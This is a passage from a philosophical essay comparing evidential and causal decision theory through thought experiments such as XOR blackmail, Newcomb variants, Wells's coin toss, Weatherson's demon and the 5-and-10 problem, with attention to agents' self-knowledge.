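Kment answers with a bet involving a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 0.4 probability of landing heads. An agent who raises her hand wins $1 if the past determined that she would keep it down *or* the coin landed heads. An agent who keeps it down wins $1 if the past determined that she would keep it down *and* the coin landed tails. Either act can win or lose without breaking a law of nature, so the agent has no outcomes to ignore. If p is her probability that the past determined her to keep her hand down, CDT values raising it at 0.6p + 0.4 dollars and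 keeping it down at 0.6p, so a CDT agent raises it. But people who raise their hands win only if the coin landed heads, 40% of the time, while people who keep them down win if it landed tails, 60% of the time. An EDT agent keeps her hand down and wins 20 cents more on average.

### Fusco: the laws as a predictor

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts Elga's algebra but denies that a CDT agent must use the same probabilities in both problems when she acts. Fusco compares the laws to a predictor. The agent is confident that D is true, but she doesn't know the state of the world in 1900 in enough detail to have any idea what D predicts about her hand. As she moves towards an act, she grows more confident that the laws predicted it.

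Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the woman would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the woman would go. The woman starts out 75% sure she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 to her, compared with 0.25 × $15 = $3.75 for going. On Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, she leans towards staying, which makes staying look even better, and she ends up certain that she will stay.

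In a second version of the problem, the predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if the prediction was that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is worth $5 more whatever the prediction was, so she takes the bus and becomes sure that her account is empty. Her beliefs were the same at the start of both problems but different by the time she acted. Likewise, Elga's agent can become confident of H as she raises her hand in Betting on the Laws, and confident that H is false as she keeps it down in Newcomb on the Past.

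If the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, Fusco adds up the prizes and treats the result as a new problem. If the bet on D pays $2,000 and keeping her hand down is worth $1,000, the agent has good reason to raise her hand. If the bet pays only $100, she keeps it down. Both choices are consistent with CDT.

This reply seems incomplete. Elga's second argument applies to any beliefs on which D is more likely than not, including those the agent has at the end of her deliberation. When she is about to raise her hand for D, she still has to compare this with keeping it down. If she had kept it down, either D or H would have been different. If D would have been false, keeping her hand down would have won the bet. She therefore has to hold D fixed in Betting on the Laws, but H fixed in Newcomb on the Past. Fusco answers a related question of Dorr's by saying that the theory needn't specify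 which of the two would have been different, but the advice appears to depend on it.

The reply also doesn't make CDT agents richer. Fusco requires agents to choose a ratifiable act when there is one. In Betting on the Past, only Bet 1 is ratifiable, so Fusco's agent takes it and loses $1.

### Kment's hybrid theory

Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and that Ahmed's cases support EDT, and proposes a theory meant to account for both. On this theory, an agent should hold fixed everything that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws of nature. When she assesses each act, she should also assume that these facts leave it possible.

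If she is certain that the facts determine what she does, then assuming that an act is possible amounts to assuming that she does it, so she should follow EDT. If she is certain that they don't, she should follow CDT. If she is unsure, the value of an act a is

P(determined | a is possible) · EDT value + P(not determined | a is possible) · CDT value,

where she calculates the EDT value on the assumption that the facts determine her act, and the CDT value on the assumption that they don't.

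Elga's agent assigns probability 0.9 to D and 0.5 to H. Suppose D and H are independent and that both acts are possible if D is false. Raising her hand is possible if D and H are both true (probability 0.45) or if D is false (probability 0.1). Given that raising it is possible, D has probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and H has probability 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Given that keeping it down is possible, D is false with probability 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and H has probability 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. She therefore raises her hand in Betting on the Laws, and also in Newcomb on the Past if M is much larger than T.

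If the deterministic laws in question are true, followers of the different rules earn the following.

| | Betting on the Past | Betting on the Laws | Newcomb on the Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | +$1 | 1 | M |
| CDT, past fixed, small violations of law | −$1 | 0 | T |
| CDT, laws fixed, different past | +$1 | 1 | M |
| Fusco's CDT | −$1 | 1 | T |
| Kment's hybrid | +$1 | 1 | M |

Strangely, the hybrid can value acts very differently depending on whether the agent thinks the unaffected facts settle what she does or only make it almost certain. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with a 99%-accurate predictor and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she believes that the unaffected facts make one of her acts 99.99% likely without settling it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 to her and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that they settle it, the values become $990,000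 and $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising, because becoming certain of determinism abruptly changes what she should believe about the box on the assumption that each act is possible.

The hybrid can also do worse than EDT when the agent is unsure whether determinism is true. In one of Kment's examples, the agent has to assert or deny a deterministic theory L, and there are three possibilities.

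| | Probability | Her act |
|---|---|---|
| L is true | 0.6 | L and the past entail denying |
| L is true | 0.1 | L and the past entail asserting |
| L is false | 0.3 | asserting has a chance of 1/7 |

L has probability 0.7 whether the agent asserts it or denies it, so an EDT agent asserts it. An agent who follows the hybrid evaluates each option using only the cases in which that option is possible. Asserting is impossible in cases with a total probability of 0.6, so she excludes them and gives asserting a value of 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Denying is possible in cases with a total probability of 0.9, so she gives it a value of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and denies L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But by her own probabilities, agents who assert L are right 70% of the time and agents who deny it are right 30% of the time.

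### Is there a real choice?

James Joyce replied to Ahmed in 2016 that if the laws determine an agent's act, she isn't really choosing, because one of her options is impossible, though she doesn't know which. He concluded that she should decide as if the deterministic laws were false, and so take Bet 1.

Kment objects that the past might determine an agent's act by determining that she genuinely decides to do it. He also offers a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. An agent who ignored the possibility of determinism would bet against it to win the dollar, even if she was 99% sure it was true. This is a very strong objection to Joyce's rule, at least if the rule covers this bet.

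Fusco is more sympathetic to Joyce, but thinks that an agent who can become confident of either act at will does face a decision, even under determinism. Schwarz is tempted to say that CDT should give no advice about either of Ahmed's cases, because it is undefined what supposing the other act would involve. CDT would then avoid giving bad advice, but the agent in Betting on the Past would still have to take one of the bets and could still lose $1.

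### What would access to internal states do?

Suppose the agent in Betting on the Past could inspect the state that determines her act and work out what follows from it. Before choosing, she would know whether P was true and therefore which bet she would take. She would have nothing left to decide, and the proof that EDT and CDT agree under full access wouldn't apply, because her probability of taking the other bet would be zero. If P was true, CDT would still recommend Bet 1 for its $10, even though she would know she wasn't going to take it.

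If she knew only her own strategy, she would still have a decision to make, but EDT and CDT would disagree about it. Suppose she knows that she will take Bet 2 with probability 0.99 and then draws her act at random. Under determinism, the past also determines the result of the draw, so P is still true exactly when she takes Bet 2. EDT values Bet 2 at $1 and Bet 1 at −$1, as before. CDT values Bet 2 at $0.89 and Bet 1 at $9.89. The past here is like a Newcomb predictor who foresees the draw, and Demski's theorem doesn't cover such predictors.

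Demski's Law of Logical Causality would make the theories agree by counting P as an effect of the agent's act. A CDT agent would then take Bet 2 and win a dollar, but she would have to believe that her act influenced the world 10,000 years ago. The theories would also agree if deliberating agents were required not to treat their acts as evidence about the past, since an EDT agent would then take Bet 1. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, finds that requirement implausible and unmotivated.

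EDT's advantage in Betting on the Past therefore depends on something the agent doesn't know about herself. But a designer couldn't give her that knowledge and still leave her a choice between the bets.

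## Are there problems where CDT outperforms EDT?

The usual example of a problem where CDT outperforms EDT is the smoking lesion, which *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) presents as the model for such problems. But the problem relies on a correlation that disappears if everyone follows EDT, and *Functional Decision Theory* recommends that philosophers abandon it. Demski's example with robots restores the correlation, but only because the robots don't know their own preferences.

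David Lewis, who defended two-boxing, looked for a better example in 1981 to answer the one-boxers' taunt, but Wells reports that he found none. A two-boxer knows that the predictor richly rewards the choice she rejects. Lewis concluded that an EDT agent can never be in that position, because if she knew that one of her options came with a rich reward, she would take it.

If an EDT agent's beliefs are accurate, she picks the option with the best average outcome among people who have the same information. CDT can still do better if the comparison begins before the agent receives that information, if she makes several choices in a row, or if her only evidence about an act comes from rare accidents.

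### Blackmail by letter

In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding $1,000 only if either her house has $1,000,000 of termite damage or she will pay, but not both. Suppose one house in 100 has the damage.

| | Sound house (99%) | Damaged house (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if she gets the letter | Letter, −$1,000 | No letter, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuses if she gets the letter | No letter, $0 | Letter, −$1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

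An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that her house is sound. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't get rid of termites. Both kinds of agent lose $1,000,000 if the house is damaged, but if it is sound, an EDT agent loses $1,000 and a CDT agent loses nothing. CDT agents are $990 better off on average, and luck doesn't explain the difference, since termites are equally common in both groups.

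The comparison favors EDT if it covers only people who have just opened a letter, since the EDT agents lose $1,000 each and the CDT agents lose $1,000,000 each. But the predictor writes to 99% of EDT agents and to only the 1% of CDT agents who have termites.

The original version, in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), has higher stakes. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. EDT again recommends paying when the message arrives, and Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT doesn't always identify the best available action.

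The homeowner makes only one choice, and self-knowledge doesn't save an EDT agent from paying unless she is certain to refuse.

Demski pointed out that updateless EDT also refuses to pay. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is worth −$10,990 and a policy of refusing is worth −$10,000, so an EDT agent who chooses her policy then will refuse. Choosing a policy in advance therefore removes CDT's advantage here, just as it removes EDT's advantage in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent who chose before the prediction would take one box.

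### Fear of cosmic rays

*Functional Decision Theory* also describes a problem in which an EDT agent turns down free money. She can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she almost always takes $1, and has taken $100 only when a ray made her do so, ending up $900 poorer each time. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1, which preserves the correlation between taking $100 and losing money. A CDT agent ignores the correlation and takes the $100, and the correlation soon disappears.

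The EDT agent loses this $99 only because she almost never takes the $100. If she usually took it, taking $1 would be the sign of a ray, and EDT would recommend the $100. Even taking it occasionally could be enough, since EDT favours the $100 as long as rays account for less than about 10% of the times she takes it. Exploring ten times as often as rays strike would meet that condition. Knowing her own strategy wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a ray changes her act after she has chosen.

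### Betting on the Yankees

In Frank Arntzenius's 2008 example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet.

If she is going to win, she gets $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she is going to lose, she loses $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses an average of $0.70 per game. According to Arntzenius, a CDT agent gives the Yankees a 90% chance whatever the predictor says, because she learns nothing about the game from the announcement alone. So she always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70 per game.

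Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, highlight two of Ahmed and Price's objections. The first is that it is odd to have predictions about whether a bet will win, and the second is that the argument applies only to how agents do in the long run. Wells explains why the long-run average is misleading. Before the announcement, EDT also favours betting on the Yankees. After it, Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors who heard the same thing. EDT seems to recommend a foreseeably worse bet only if one combines its advice from after the announcement with the averages from before it.

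The CDT agent's profit is also doubtful, because she makes it only if she has no beliefs about which bet she will choose. If she knows that she will bet on the Yankees and then hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Yankees will lose, so she now prefers the Red Sox. But if she expects to switch, she prefers the Yankees again. In Wells's version, the agent can pay a small fee before the season to silence the predictor. An EDT agent pays it, as does a CDT agent who can foresee her own indecision, and they end up equally rich.

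### Wells's coin toss

In Newcomb Coin Toss, Wells tries to give everyone the same opportunities. As in the story of Watson and Dudley, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. But after the distributor fills the box, a predictor sets a light according to whether it expects the agent to buy the box.

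| | He predicts that she will buy | He predicts that she will take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains the check | Coin toss sets the light | Light on |
| The box contains the invoice | Light off | Coin toss sets the light |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and he would have turned the light off if the box contained the invoice. Buying the box therefore proves that it contains the check, but if she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free proves that it contains the invoice, but if she buys it, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the check.

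| EDT value | Buy | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If she looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees. But before she looks, her choice gives her no evidence about what the box contains, and she would much rather take it for free. She knows that looking will change her mind and cost her $3,000, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average.

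A CDT agent looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever it shows, which saves her $3,000. She gains $1,000 on average, $2,000 more than the EDT agent, although the same fair coin determined the contents of both their boxes.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Wells calculates that if the predictor is right 99% of the time and the light is on, buying is worth $2,900 to the EDT agent and taking the box for free is worth $2,700. When the light is off, buying is worth −$3,700 and taking the box for free is worth −$3,900, so she buys in both cases. If the predictor is right less than about 97% of the time, however, she will take the box for free, as the CDT agent does.

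Because of the fee, the objection to Arntzenius's example doesn't apply here. If everyone had to look at the light, EDT agents would lose $2,000 on average and CDT agents would gain $1,000. But buyers would still do better than non-buyers who had seen the light in the same state, and would be poorer overall only because the light comes on for 25% of buyers and for 75% of those who take the box for free. With the fee, an EDT agent expects to lose money before she has seen the light, and would gladly trade places with someone who was going to follow CDT.

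### Ahmed's answer

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) argues that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which this claim about EDT is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from Wells's example. In each, EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though Ahmed allows that EDT's followers typically have better opportunities. Ahmed also offers a case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's but end up poorer.

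In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes Ahmed's complaint that the two agents aren't in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. The EDT agent knows she will use EDT at the second step, and the CDT agent knows she will use CDT. If they had the same expectations about the second step, they would make the same choice at the first. A CDT agent who expected to switch to EDT before seeing the light would also pay the $2,000. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that Wells's agents face different decision problems.

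Weatherson replies that this objection would also rule out Newcomb's problem as an argument against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent believes the opaque box is empty and the EDT agent believes it is full, because they expect to make different choices. This reply seems right. The agents in Wells's problem have different expectations only because their theories will recommend different choices, and when both expectations are accurate, the CDT agents earn more.

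An EDT agent could avoid the loss if she could commit to both steps at the start. She would plan to look at the light and take the box for free anyway, and would gain $1,000 on average. She could still make this commitment after the prediction, whereas a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would have to commit before it. Wells objects that the inability to commit doesn't explain why EDT agents do worse than CDT agents, who can't commit either. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* points out more generally that every popular decision theory can recommend a plan in advance and then advise against carrying it out.

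Wells's problem therefore depends on a sequence of choices and, unless the predictor can foresee the agent's random draw, on her limited self-knowledge. If she knew her own strategy and the predictor knew nothing more about her act, she would learn nothing new about his prediction from buying the box. She would then take the box for free after looking, and would have no reason to pay the fee.

### Signals to a demon

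Weatherson gives a different example, in which the agent acts only once. She sees how a fair coin lands and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon can't see the coin, but he hears what she says and tries to guess how it landed. He has already predicted her strategy, meaning what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. If her answer tells him nothing about the coin, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are as follows.

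| | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, her expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted she would say after tails.

| After tails | He predicted "Up" | He predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
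| She says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

After tails, an EDT agent who trusts the demon's predictions says "Down", because she expects 44 from it and only 34 from "Up". But the demon then knows that "Up" means heads, so she gets only 40 after heads, and her average is 42. An agent who always says "Up" tells the demon nothing. She averages 34 after tails, 220 after heads, and 127 overall.

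Only some versions of CDT earn the 127. Arntzenius's version recommends "Down" after tails, as EDT does. Gallow's and Wedgwood's recommend "Up", because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. Spencer's and Fusco's allow either. On Joyce's, the answer depends on how likely the agent initially thought she was to say each. So the example shows that Gallow's version of CDT can outperform EDT, but not that CDT in general does.

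Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply here. When the coin lands tails, the EDT agent and the follower of Gallow's theory both believe that they would have said "Up" after heads, and that the demon foresaw it.

The EDT agent's problem isn't a lack of self-knowledge either. An agent who knows whether she says "Up" or "Down" after tails prefers the answer she knows she gives. Both strategies are therefore stable, and Demski's theorem doesn't determine which one an agent will reach. But if an EDT agent chose a policy before the demon made his prediction, she would decide always to say "Up", because that policy has the higher average.

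Weatherson doesn't count this as a victory for CDT. If the agent got 50 instead of 400 when she said "Up" after heads and the demon guessed tails, EDT agents would earn 42 and CDT agents 39.5. Yet neither theory's advice would change, because that payoff doesn't affect what the agent should do after tails. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't consistently use the wealth of one-boxers as an argument against CDT.

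### Paying for a red light

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers choose acts that bring good news. Isaacs and Levinstein think the charge is correct but that Newcomb's problem is a poor way to show it, because functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, for a reason unrelated to good news. So they constructed a case in which EDT's advice is wrong according to both CDT and functional decision theory.

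John's captors toss a fair coin, and will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds and sees a red or green light in each. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails, and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He then forgets the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

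John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he puts his chance of torture at 90%. If he pays, the two lights must be either red and red or green and red. In the first case, the second light gives him no new information and his chance of torture is 90%. In the second case, the evidence from the two lights cancels out and the chance is 50%. John doesn't know which case he is in, so his probability of torture given that he pays is below 90%, and an EDT agent therefore pays.

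Paying has no effect on the coin, so half of those who pay face torture, as do half of those who don't. EDT agents pay $1.09 on average and get only extra red lights, which make each red light less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send false warnings along with its real ones. EDT wouldn't recommend paying for the false warnings, since they don't prevent any migraines. But someone who had just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid for them, and John's payment now is evidence that he also paid earlier.

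Whether John should pay under EDT depends on what he should believe when he can't tell which round he is in. On one view, he learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar. To avoid this dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which makes one light bright and the other dim, so no two lights look the same. They argue that all the major views then give the same probabilities. John's probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does.

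In this version, John has to treat his choice after a dim red light as evidence of what he does after a bright one. Under the narrower version of EDT, which also avoids the losing bet in Conitzer's coloured rooms, he would treat that choice as evidence only about moments when he sees the same light. He sees a dim red light at most once, so paying gives him no evidence of a better outcome.

Isaacs and Levinstein say that the tickle defence can't help John, because only his actual choice matters and no inclination could screen it off. This seems too strong. If John knew his strategy and drew each round's act from it separately, instead of being certain to repeat himself, paying now wouldn't be evidence that he had paid before, so an EDT agent would keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that requiring ratifiable choices would probably change EDT's advice, but they doubt the requirement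 is justified.

The case therefore depends on limited self-knowledge. It doesn't need a sequence of choices the way Wells's does, since John isn't paying to prevent a later mistake. A version with twins who are sure to choose alike doesn't need the memory loss either. But if John could choose his policy before the first round, he would see that the chance of torture was 50% either way and decide not to pay.

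### When doing nothing is best

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) argues that EDT can't represent an ordinary piece of reasoning. In Vassend's example, a computer usually works well but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and the owner has no technical skill. She thinks that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that anything she tries will make it less likely. She concludes that she should leave it alone.

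On EDT, an act makes no difference to an outcome if the outcome's probability given the act equals its overall probability. The overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given each act, so if one of these equals the average, the others can't all be below it. Suppose the computer will work with probability 0.9 if the owner leaves it alone and 0.5 if she tinkers with it, and there is a 10% chance that she will tinker. The overall probability that it will work is then 0.86. Leaving it alone raises that probability to 0.9, so on EDT, leaving it alone does make a difference.

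CDT compares the effects of each act with how the computer would be if undisturbed. Doing nothing leaves the causal graph and its probabilities unchanged, while tinkering cuts the causal links that keep the computer working, so both of the owner's thoughts can be true.

CDT doesn't outperform EDT here, because 0.9 is still more than 0.5, so an EDT agent also leaves the computer alone. Vassend objects to the EDT agent's reasons, since people often have no precise probabilities and can reach the right decision only by reasoning as the owner does. One reply is that EDT could use two sets of probabilities, one for the undisturbed computer and one for the computer together with the owner's possible acts. Vassend answers that only causal thinking would motivate this, and that EDT barely differs from CDT if its supporters may use any causal reasoning to arrive at their probabilities.

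The contradiction also requires the owner to think she might tinker. If she is certain she won't, the overall probability is the same as the probability given that she leaves the computer alone, 0.9. The probability given tinkering can still be 0.5, as long as she can assign probabilities conditional on an act she is certain not to take. Vassend's argument allows this.

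## When is missing self-knowledge a design fault?

Most of the wins in the earlier problems, for both EDT and CDT, go to agents who don't know some fact about what causes their actions. If every such gap in self-knowledge counts as bad design, the 2017 claim is true by definition, but then CDT can't outperform EDT without a badly designed agent either, and the asymmetry between the theories disappears. The definition also makes every human badly designed, since nobody can inspect their own brain state before choosing.

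Under a more useful test, missing self-knowledge is a design fault only if a competent designer could have supplied it and still left the agent with a choice to make.

| What the agent doesn't know | Who gains from the gap | Could a designer close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own preferences | CDT with Demski's robots, EDT with the payoffs reversed | Yes, if the preferences are written down somewhere |
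| What it has already done | CDT on the mission without a record, EDT in Three Awakenings | Usually |
| Whether it will carry out its choice | EDT, when two prisoners slip together | No, but the agent can evaluate choices instead of acts |
| What a predictor knows about it | EDT in Newcomb's problem, CDT in Wells's coin toss | Only in part |
| Its next act, when expecting an act makes it pay less | Neither | No |

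Hidden preferences are clearly a fault in Demski's robots, since a designer could fix it just by letting the world-model read the utility function that the decision module already uses. Demski later called the example very contrived and asked whether there were more natural ones. An agent is harder to repair if its preferences aren't written down anywhere. A person's preferences, for example, are spread through her habits and reactions, and she sometimes learns what she wants by noticing what she does.

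A missing record is a design fault if the designer could easily have made the agent keep one, as with the agent that never logged whether it had calculated. Sleeping Beauty's case is different because the researchers make her forget. Even a well-designed agent has the same problem if someone else can wipe its memory.

### Slips between choice and act

Someone can know what she has chosen without knowing what she will do. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a version of the prisoner's dilemma by Bas van Fraassen that depends on this. Each of two similar prisoners may choose to confess and then stay silent by accident, or the reverse. Neither prisoner's slip causes the other's, but when one slips, the other tends to slip too.

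Without slips, Eells's defence of EDT would work as usual, and an EDT prisoner would confess. But a slip doesn't come from her beliefs and desires, so however well she knows them, her act is still evidence about whether she has slipped, and therefore about whether her twin has.

In the earlier example, the twins serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she serves none and the other serves eight. Suppose both have chosen to confess, but one time in ten both slip and stay silent instead, and neither ever slips alone. If one twin stays silent, she must have slipped, so the other has slipped too and they serve one year each. If she confesses, they serve five years each. An EDT agent who compares these two acts prefers silence. Making slips rarer wouldn't change this, because silence would still mean that both had slipped.

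Armendt considers this preference a mistake and evidence that CDT is better than even the most sophisticated EDT. But the EDT prisoners serve less time on average. If both choose silence, they each serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 years, while two CDT prisoners who choose to confess each serve 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 years.

The difference disappears if the EDT agent evaluates her choices instead of her completed acts. Suppose she knows that her twin will choose to confess. Choosing to confess then means an average of 4.6 years in prison, and choosing silence means 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, so she chooses to confess. Choosing to confess would also be better if her twin were going to choose silence. A designer can't prevent slips, but can decide whether the agent evaluates choices or completed acts. Evaluating choices seems more sensible because deliberation directly produces only a choice, although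 here it leads to longer prison sentences.

Eells and Elliott Sober tried to exclude such cases. They said an agent should regard the direction of a slip as random with respect to the outcome. If she thought her act would match her twin's however she deliberated, they argued, there would be no point in applying standards of rational choice to her problem. Armendt replies that only extreme cases are like that. In the example above, each prisoner still does what she chose nine times in ten. Armendt adds that EDT still fails in problems to which standards of rational choice apply, even if they apply only to some degree.

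### Limits that no design removes

When a predictor knows more about an agent than she does, the agent's design isn't necessarily at fault. Better self-knowledge can protect her from a seller who relies on predicting her purchases, but no designer can guarantee that nobody will ever know more about her than she does.

Self-knowledge also has limits that don't depend on other people. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent who is part of the world must use a model small enough to fit inside it and must reason about itself as one of the world's parts. The agent generally can't learn its decision by running its whole decision procedure in advance, because that procedure would include the advance run.

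Demski gives an example where the circumstances alone make an act unpredictable to the agent. Someone offers her $100, minus an amount that depends on how strongly she expected the act she takes. For example, she might choose between going left and going right, and lose a dollar for each percentage point of confidence. If she is 70% sure that she will go left, left pays $30 and right pays $70, so she goes right. If she is certain that she will go left, right pays $100. The two acts pay the same only if she thinks them equally likely, and then she can't say which she will take. So no agent who always takes the better-paid act can be sure beforehand which act she will take.

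This limit favours neither theory. She already knows how strongly she expected each act, so she learns nothing about the payoff from her act, and EDT and CDT agree on the act's value. Demski's Theorem 1 only requires her to know the probabilities of her acts, which she does. Her ignorance would matter if something she cared about depended on how she broke the tie, for instance because a predictor had foreseen it.

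### Should an agent predict her own choice?

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her own acts while deciding between them. If they are right, a deliberating agent shouldn't have the self-knowledge that Demski's theorem assumes.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue against assigning probabilities to one's own acts while deliberating. Suppose the agent prefers act a to act b, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she does a. She can accept the bet and then do a, so she profits at any price below $10. Her fair price is therefore $10, which corresponds to a probability of 1. If her betting prices express her beliefs, she is certain that she will do a. But Levi holds that an act she is certain she won't do is not an option for her. Act a is then her only option, and a theory of rational choice has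 nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi gives up the probabilities for her own acts. He allows that she could have them without contradicting herself, but thinks they would be useless for deliberation.

Jeffrey's version of EDT assigns a probability to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent will do, so Levi rejects it. He also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of the act given the prediction. Suppose that this is 0.99, and let x be the agent's probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. She needs x to work out how likely the million is if she one-boxes. But x also determines how likely she is to one-box, at

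0.99x + 0.01(1 − x).

If an agent can't have a probability for her own act, she can't have x either. Levi concludes that such problems aren't real conflicts between CDT and its rivals. If he is right, neither CDT nor EDT could outperform the other in them.

EDT could avoid this argument if it started from the probabilities of outcomes given each act and assigned no probabilities to the acts themselves. An agent who started with a 99% probability of a correct prediction given either choice would still take one box. So Levi's view rules out Jeffrey's way of calculating conditional probabilities, but it doesn't obviously make EDT and CDT agree.

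The main objection is that prices for bets on one's own acts don't measure belief. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek compares them to a bet on falling asleep. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he would lie awake worrying. Hájek also distinguishes being certain that one won't do something from being unable to do it. A diner who is sure she will order red wine can still order white. And an agent may be certain that she will choose rationally while still working out which option is rational.

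Spohn argues instead that an agent's probabilities for her own acts play no role in choosing. She compares how much she likes the results of each act, however likely she is to do it. Ahmed's example Psycho Insurance suggests that these probabilities can be useful. In it, an agent can press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if a predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 if he didn't. She can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The predictor is reliable, so she will take the bet.

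| | Predicted pressing | Predicted not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

Suppose a CDT agent starts out 70% sure the predictor expected her to press. Not pressing is then worth 0.3 × $0.50 − 0.7 × $1.50 = −$0.90, so she presses and accepts a certain loss of $0.50. Schwarz replies that her beliefs about the prediction should change along with her beliefs about what she will do. If she becomes convinced that she won't press, she will also be convinced that the predictor foresaw this, and not pressing is worth $0.50. Schwarz's version of CDT picks the best of the stable choices, so she doesn't press and ends up a dollar better off. She could hardly reach that choice this way without some view of how likely she was to press.

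Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the Levi-Spohn view but think much of the dispute is about words. They compare a deliberating agent to a detective who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it and is now reconsidering in light of new evidence. She may remember the figure, but reporting it as her current opinion would be misleading. Whether it still counts as a probability depends on how broadly one uses the word "probability". *Prediction and Decision* (2026) treats a decision as itself a view of the future. On this account, people may rely on their own agency without evidence of how likely they are to do what they decide, until something shows they are wrong.

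Whatever a designer calls these estimates, an agent that faces predictors needs some estimate of its own behaviour, because the estimate helps it infer what the predictors have done.

### Too much certainty

EDT also has a problem when an agent is too sure of what it will do. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. EDT then leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined, and a program that needs a number could end up using any number. If that number is below 5, the agent takes the $5, as it was certain it would. A CDT agent doesn't have this problem and takes the $10.

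An agent that reasons by proof can make a similar mistake. In ordinary logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. An agent that proves this sentence before deciding, and acts on it, will take the $5, which makes the sentence true.

The mistake disappears if the agent gives itself even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the $10, because it then correctly values that act at $10 and takes it. Exploration therefore solves the problem, but it makes the agent occasionally do the wrong thing on purpose.

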